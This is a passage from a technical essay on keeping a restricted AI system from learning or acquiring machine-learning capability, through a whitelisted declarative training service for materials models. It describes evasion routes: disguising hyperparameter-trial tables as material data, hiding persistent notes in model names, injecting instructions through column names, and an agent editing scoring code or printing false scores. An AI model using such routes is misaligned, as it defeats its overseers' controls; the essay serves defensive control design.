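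The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed tool can also train models that matter. Suppose the restricted system has a table of its past designs, with a column recording whether the engineers approved each one. Without any language-model agent, it could use AutoGluon to predict that column. AutoGluon, working as intended, would produce a model of human approval, which is very close to Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model. The system could then search for designs that score well on this model, and the engineers' review would no longer be an independent check.

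A fixed pipeline therefore reveals little about how to build AI systems, so it suits a system from which developers have withheld self-improvement expertise. It gives much less protection to a system that is meant to have no models of humans, because the danger in that case comes from the data. The company would have to keep records of people's decisions out of the tables, whichever tool it used.

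If a very capable system could work out machine learning by itself, withholding that knowledge and denying it an agent would both matter less. The argument against an agent is strongest for systems that are good enough at science to be useful but would need a long time to rediscover modern machine learning, because an agent could save them that time.

### Other ways to limit the danger

Drexler would probably object to the assumption that restoring the ability also restores the danger. He argues that AI development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. Separate services could handle them and together improve AI very quickly, without any one system rewriting itself. This process could produce a self-improving agent but wouldn't need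 one.

In this picture, it is normal for a materials system to call a model-building service. The system can be highly capable without being able to develop AI itself. Safety depends on how people organise the services. Drexler suggests that some services could propose designs while others criticise them, predict whether people would approve, or test the product before anyone uses it. He also argues that a system can stay focused on its task even if it knows a lot about the world, so keeping it ignorant on purpose seems less necessary.

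Drexler's account is partly a description of AI development in 2019 and partly a recommendation. Since then, the technology has moved away from the separation he describes. A single general coding agent can now prepare data, write GPU code, post-train a language model and test the result. People can still split these jobs among sessions with different permissions, but the agent's design no longer separates them. Drexler accepts that AI services could make it easier to develop dangerous agents.

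The separation also depends on what requests each service will accept. A materials system that can order only models that predict properties of compounds remains an ordinary customer. But if it can send any request to a service that develops AI, the two together can do what a single self-improving agent could, with the work split between them. Drexler's view therefore doesn't refute the argument about tools, but it suggests that monitoring and limiting the services may matter more than keeping the customer from knowing machine learning.

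In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry more about an AI system's agency than about its knowledge of any particular subject. They warn against building generalist agents, which can plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people can do. As a possible alternative, they propose "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would help people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system might know a great deal about machine learning, since its safety would come from its lack of goals.

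This proposal also shows that useful research may not need an agent at every step. A model that predicts bulk moduli doesn't act on its predictions, and tabular foundation models already work this way on a small scale. Whether a non-agentic system could carry out a whole research programme is still unknown.

Connecting a non-agentic system to an ML agent would cause a problem similar to the one with restricted systems. Suppose the non-agentic system answers a question by recommending a new model, and a program automatically sends that recommendation to an agent, which trains the model and sends back the results. The first system still has no goals, but the combination plans, acts and revises its plans. A person could prevent this by reading each recommendation before starting the agent, though this would slow the process somewhat.

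## Designing a declarative, whitelisted interface

A company can keep a tool's machine-learning capabilities away from a restricted system by limiting the requests that system can make. With a declarative interface, the caller fills in fixed fields that describe the required model but cannot specify how to build it. A whitelist lists the permitted values for each field, and the program rejects everything else.

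Declarative tools already exist, although their developers wanted to save users work, not restrict what they could do. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (Molino and Ré, 2021) compares these tools with databases. An SQL query specifies which records to retrieve, and the database determines how to find them. Similarly, a user describes the data and the task in a configuration file, and the declarative tool turns it into a training pipeline.

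### What existing systems leave to the caller

*Ludwig* (Molino, Dudin and Miryala, 2019) describes an open-source toolbox from Uber for training neural networks. The user lists the input and output columns and gives each a type, such as number, category, text or image. Ludwig has defaults for everything else and returns a trained network and its predictions. Configuration files for four well-known networks took 8 to 10 lines each, while programs for the same networks in ordinary libraries averaged between about 200 and 2,000 lines.

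Apple's Overton (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) leaves engineers even fewer modelling choices. An engineer supplies a schema that lists the inputs and tasks, and a data file with the labels. Overton chooses the network and its hyperparameters, weighs conflicting labels, and returns a model ready for use. The team deliberately left hyperparameters out of the schema and kept engineers from choosing architectures by hand, so engineers who want a better model have to improve the data.

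BigQuery, Google's cloud database, may have the closest match to what the company needs. Google Cloud's *The CREATE MODEL statement for AutoML models* lists six options. The caller chooses between predicting a number and predicting a category, picks an error measure, and sets a budget of 1 to 72 hours. The other three options specify an encryption key, the label column, and the column that assigns rows to the training, validation and test sets. The trained model stays in the database, where the caller can query it for predictions.

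*Lale* (Baudart, Hirzel and colleagues, 2020) describes a Python library from IBM in which the user writes as much of the pipeline as she likes and a search fills in the rest. Each algorithm has a schema that lists its settings, their permitted ranges and the combinations that don't work. The user can also narrow a schema, for instance to limit a boosted-tree model to two to six trees.

Overton's schema suits a restricted system well because the caller never sees a hyperparameter. Ré and colleagues report that many services had not changed their schemas in over a year, so a person could review each schema without causing much delay. Lale's schemas let a program check a request before it trains anything. Baudart and colleagues give an example of ordinary code without such a check, in which an invalid pair of settings caused an error only after ten minutes of computing.

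Other features of these tools would undermine the restriction. A Ludwig file can also set the optimiser, the learning rate and dozens of other details, and users can register modules they have written. Lale shows users which settings the search chose. It also lets them replace a schema, so a narrow schema restricts the caller only if the company controls it. BigQuery has a second, much broader statement, described in Google Cloud's *The CREATE MODEL statement*. Its more than 100 options include a network's layer sizes and connections to models on other servers, so the company would have to block that statement.

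A restricted system can learn about machine learning from helpful error messages. The one in Baudart and colleagues' example explained which penalty a particular solver supports. The system should get only a code that means "refused". Google Cloud's *The ML.TRAINING_INFO function* describes a BigQuery function that also reports the loss, learning rate and duration of each training step. Anyone with the permissions to create a model also has the permissions to use this function, so the company can't block it by withholding permissions and would have to put its own service between the restricted system and BigQuery.

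### A specification for bulk moduli

Suppose the company builds such a service for its materials system. Its engineers register each kind of table in advance, and the system fills in four fields. The limits below are examples.

| Part of the request | Permitted values | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Chemical formula, crystal structure, bulk modulus | Company |
| Target | Bulk modulus, above 0 and up to 600 GPa | Company |
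| Task type | Number, yes or no, one of several categories, later value in a series | System |
| Metric | Mean absolute error, RMSE, accuracy, log loss, AUC | System |
| Model family | Linear model, nearest neighbours, random forest, boosted trees, Gaussian process, small neural network, tabular foundation model, automatic | System |
| Time limit | 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours | System |
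| Size limit | 20,000 rows, one GPU, 500 MB for the finished model | Company |

For the table of 10,000 compounds, the system might request a number, mean absolute error, the automatic family and two hours. The service then carries out these steps:

1. It copies the four values into a new request and discards whatever else the system sent.
2. It checks the table against the schema and computes the features from the formulas and crystal structures.
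3. It splits the rows by chemical system and trains the model with a fixed pipeline, in a container with no network connection.
4. It gives the model a random name and keeps it on its own server.
5. It sends back a report with three entries: whether the job succeeded, the error on held-out compounds to the nearest gigapascal, and whether the model beat a prediction of the average.

The system can send new compounds to the sealed predictor and get back bulk moduli, also rounded to the nearest gigapascal, but it never receives the weights, code, training log or name of the winning algorithm. If the service reports errors of 63 or more as 63, the three entries in a report carry at most 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 bits. Twenty reports a day would carry at most 160 bits, or about three words of text.

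Predictions can reveal more. A single decision tree's output changes in steps, whereas a linear model's changes smoothly, so a caller who makes enough queries could learn something about the model. Rounding the predictions makes this harder but not impossible.

The four fields allow

4 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 640

different requests, so each request carries at most log₂ 640 ≈ 9.3 bits. By comparison, a prompt of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could carry up to

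2,000 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 34,000 bits

This is an upper bound because most token sequences are nonsense, but an ordinary prompt still has ample room for a detailed plan to train a language model.

Some of the 640 requests make no sense, such as using RMSE to score predictions of a category. Only nine pairs of task and metric are valid, and a Lale-style rule that rejects the others would leave 288 requests, or 8.2 bits. The company could also remove the choice of model family and always use the automatic setting. That would leave 36 requests, or 5.2 bits, and the system would no longer need any information about boosted trees.

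A low bit count only limits how much the caller can specify. If one permitted value started an ML agent with instructions to improve the caller, a single bit would be enough to do harm. The company therefore has to consider both how many values there are and what each one makes the service do.

It also has to look for free text in unexpected places. A BigQuery model name can have up to 1,024 letters, digits and underscores, so it can hold about 6,100 bits, over 600 times as much as the four fields. The name doesn't affect training, but the system could use it to store notes that survive after the company deletes the system's memory. The service assigns the names to prevent this.

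### The dataset is an open channel

The caller also supplies the data. A table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns of 32-bit numbers contains 6.4 million bits, about 190 times the upper bound for the prompt. BigQuery's short list of options does not cover the data either, because the caller selects the training data with an SQL query, which can combine tables and compute new columns.

The numbers given to a fixed pipeline determine what the model learns, even though the pipeline doesn't treat them as instructions. Suppose each row describes a training run instead of a compound. The columns give the learning rate, the number of layers and the batch size, and the target is the final loss. AutoGluon would fit this table like any other, so an otherwise harmless tool would produce a model that predicts how well a network will train, much like the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The caller could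 then screen a million combinations of settings in minutes, just as it screens compounds, and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

Such tables are easy to produce. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the eight main methods that searched the 14 fixed settings made about 10,200 trials, nearly the same as the number of rows in the table of bulk moduli. A tool may also supply the table. Google Cloud's *The ML.TRIAL_INFO function* describes a BigQuery function that returns one row for each trial of a hyperparameter search, with its settings and metrics. A caller who can use this function could send its output back as training data.

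The danger depends on what else the restricted system can do. If it can't train networks, download results or see the tool's own trials, it has no such table to send. The resulting model would also cover only the settings in the table's columns, so it could recommend a learning rate for a transformer but couldn't come up with the transformer architecture itself.

Checking column names and ranges catches honest mistakes and careless misuse, but a caller can easily disguise the data. They could label the learning rate "density" and rescale the losses to look like values between 50 and 300 gigapascals. Tree-based models depend on the order of the values in each input column, so the rescaling barely affects them, and the caller can convert the predictions back afterwards.

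The specification makes this harder by accepting only formulas and crystal structures as inputs. The service computes the density itself, so the caller would have to find a plausible compound whose real features happened to encode each training run. Even then, the target would be wrong for that compound. The service can detect this by recalculating the bulk modulus of a few random rows from quantum mechanics. If a fraction f of the rows is false, checking m rows finds at least one with probability

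1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Nearly every row in a table of disguised training runs is false, so checking five rows would almost certainly expose the disguise. At 10 processor-hours per check, that would take 50 processor-hours. If only a tenth of the rows were false, five checks would find a false row 41% of the time, and 50 checks would find one more than 99% of the time.

Recalculation doesn't work for properties that nobody can compute reliably, such as the strength of a steel. For those, laboratory instruments could send their measurements straight to the service, and the system could choose which samples to include but not change the values. The system would have to wait for someone to connect each new instrument.

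A person should also review every schema, mainly to consider what the system could do with a model that predicts the target. In the earlier example, the reviewer would notice the column of engineers' approvals. Reviewing a schema might take a few hours, but approving every request as well would take much longer. At ten minutes each, twenty requests a day would take more than three hours, and a tired reviewer might start approving everything.

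Rate limits take less effort. BigQuery runs at most five AutoML training jobs at a time by default, although a customer can ask for more. A daily limit slows any attempt to learn about algorithms by sending many tables, but it doesn't stop one carefully made table from doing harm. It would also delay legitimate work when the system needs many models in a day. It would be reasonable to review each schema once, check the data automatically, and send a person only the requests that fail a check or exceed the daily limit.

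### Where a language model may sit

The service can use a language model without giving the caller an agent. For example, the language model could propose settings during the search, and the program would use only those on the whitelist, as in the fixed loops described earlier.

Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that this also limits how much a stronger language model changes the outcome. They compared versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters. When the models could only suggest values for the 14 settings, the small one scored 0.9908 bits per byte and the large one 0.9904. When they could edit the code, the scores were 0.9910 and 0.9814. Two sizes of one model are limited evidence, and both models stayed close to the starting settings when they could only suggest values. A stronger model might find better values, but it still couldn't add a new kind of network.

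The proposer's explanations must stay inside the service, since they may contain the knowledge that the company is withholding. The proposer also shouldn't read any text from the caller, because a column name or a cell could contain an instruction that a language model might follow. This risk is small if the company chooses the column names and the table contains only formulas, structures and numbers.

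A language model can also translate a plain-language request into the four fields. People who don't know machine learning seem to need this help. Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, asked 16 self-described novices to describe the data, the desired output, the goal and the evaluation metric in a form based on the inputs of an existing AutoML tool. None correctly identified the metric, and most of their descriptions of the data were too vague for the tool to use. A restricted system might have more statistical knowledge than these participants but the same trouble with terms such as AUC.

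In Starkova and Howley's own tool, a language model discusses the columns with the user, collects examples of inputs and expected outputs, and formulates the task. Users can also download the source code. These features suit people who want to understand their model, but they would teach a restricted system what it is meant not to learn. Its translator should reply only with the completed fields or with questions from a fixed list, such as "Do large errors matter more than small ones?"

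With this arrangement, the system can send the translator a long message, but the training service receives only one of the 640 requests. If the message tricks the translator, the worst result is a badly chosen request, provided the translator has no tools and no other way to reach the training service.

### Instructions and enforcement

A company could instead connect the system to an ordinary ML agent and tell the agent to train only models of materials, return no code and leave certain files alone. This would be easier to set up, but the restrictions would depend on the agent following its instructions every time.

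In Karpathy's autoresearch, only the instructions keep the agent from editing the evaluation function in `prepare.py`, as the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch* point out. Making that file read-only would solve only part of the problem, because the code that stops each run and prints the final score is in `train.py`, which the agent has to edit. The agent could still remove the stopping rule or print a false score.

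Instructions may be enough for one researcher's experiment, but a service that runs thousands of jobs needs more. If an agent independently broke a rule in one run out of 1,000, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The rate could also rise if a caller learned which requests tend to get past the instruction.

A rule is enforced when the caller lacks the access needed to break it. In the materials service, the program that checks requests runs on a separate machine, under an account that the restricted system can't use. It has no function for running code from a request, so a more persuasive request can't get code run. The timer and the scoring code also run outside the training container.

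This protection can also fail if the checking program has a bug or an engineer grants the wrong permission. But people can inspect a short checking program line by line and test it repeatedly, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights to confirm that it will always follow its instructions.

### Testing the restriction

There seems to be no published test of an interface like this with a restricted system as the caller, so the tests here are proposals. The simplest is to send the service thousands of faulty requests, with unknown fields, values just outside the permitted range, extra columns or code in place of numbers. The service should refuse them all with the same short error code. If it refuses 3,000 random faulty requests, the failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This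 estimate doesn't apply to a clever caller, which wouldn't choose its requests at random.

A capable ML agent would therefore make a better tester than the restricted system. Engineers could give it access to the service and ask it to obtain a better language model, or useful advice on how to train one. Its knowledge of machine learning may help it find ways to do this that the restricted system would miss for now. The engineers should also run the same agent without the service and compare the results, because it might complete the task from its own knowledge.

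Engineers can also test the checks by mixing disguised tables with genuine ones. Ferreira and colleagues' trials would suit this test because their settings and scores have the right form. Suppose the engineers mix 100 disguised tables with 900 genuine ones, and the checks flag 95 of the disguised tables and 18 of the genuine ones. Five disguised tables have passed, and a person has 113 flagged tables to read. Stricter checks might catch the other five but would send more genuine tables to the reviewer.

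The company also needs to know whether the system picks up knowledge of machine learning through ordinary use of the service. It could have one copy of the system use the service for 1,000 jobs while another copy does similar work with models that engineers supply. Both would then take the same test without the service. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the test should avoid questions that a system can answer by eliminating implausible choices. If the copy that used the service does better, it has learned some machine learning from using it.

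### Measuring the loss of accuracy

To measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy, the company's engineers can build a second model for each of several past tables, using any method they like, and compare it with the service's model on the same held-out rows. In the invented example from the acceptance procedure, the agent's script beat the foundation model by 0.8 gigapascals. If the service offered only the foundation model, the restriction would reduce accuracy by that difference, or about 5%. This loss may be acceptable for screening, because the system recalculates the most promising compounds anyway.

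Published results show that restricting the available choices can have little effect on performance. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, TPE, which could change only the 14 settings, matched free code editing with Opus 4.6. Baudart and colleagues ran Auto-sklearn with its full set of classifiers and with only AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple models. Across 14 of the 15 datasets, the restriction lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on average. The largest loss was 3.2 points, and the restricted version did better on three datasets. On the remaining dataset, the unrestricted version often returned a dummy model, so the comparison means little.

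A badly chosen restriction can reduce accuracy much more. Another search space that Baudart and colleagues tested was about 14 points less accurate than Auto-sklearn on two of the same datasets. Averages can hide a serious loss on the one table that matters, so the company should look at the worst results too. It should also expect larger losses when the useful information is in files that the schema doesn't accept.

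### Extending the whitelist

Sooner or later, the system will need something that the whitelist doesn't allow. Suppose the service keeps refusing requests for larger tables, and the engineers find that a graph neural network would be more accurate on them. They could add it in the following way:

1. An engineer writes the proposal, using the log of refused requests as evidence. The restricted system can't argue for the change in free text, because that would reopen the channel that the fields closed.
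2. The engineer drafts a schema for the new option. *Mining Documentation to Extract Hyperparameter Schemas* (2020) describes software that generates such schemas from a library's documentation. Searches with the generated schemas reached an average accuracy of 88.1% on 15 datasets, compared with 88.5% for schemas that people had curated. A generated schema is therefore a good draft, but accuracy says nothing about safety, so a person still has to remove unnecessary settings.
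3. A reviewer who didn't write the proposal asks what the option lets the caller state, what new data it accepts, what comes back, and whether the code can reach files or the network.
4. The engineers test the option on past tables. If it doesn't improve accuracy by a useful amount, they leave it out.
5. They repeat the tests of the restriction on the whole service, since a new option may be safe alone but not in combination with an old one.
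6. They release it as a new version with a fixed list of permitted values, and keep the old version so that they can switch back.

Adding the graph neural network would raise the number of model families from eight to nine and the number of possible requests from 640 to 720. This adds only 0.2 bits but introduces a new kind of model, so the reviewer can't rely on the bit count.

Adding new data types requires the most care, because the input and output types determine what kind of model gets built. In Ludwig, text input with category output gives a text classifier, and image input with text output gives an image captioner. If the materials service accepted text as both input and output, the system could order a small language model by changing two words in its request. The company would take less risk by adding many new ways to predict a number from a crystal structure.
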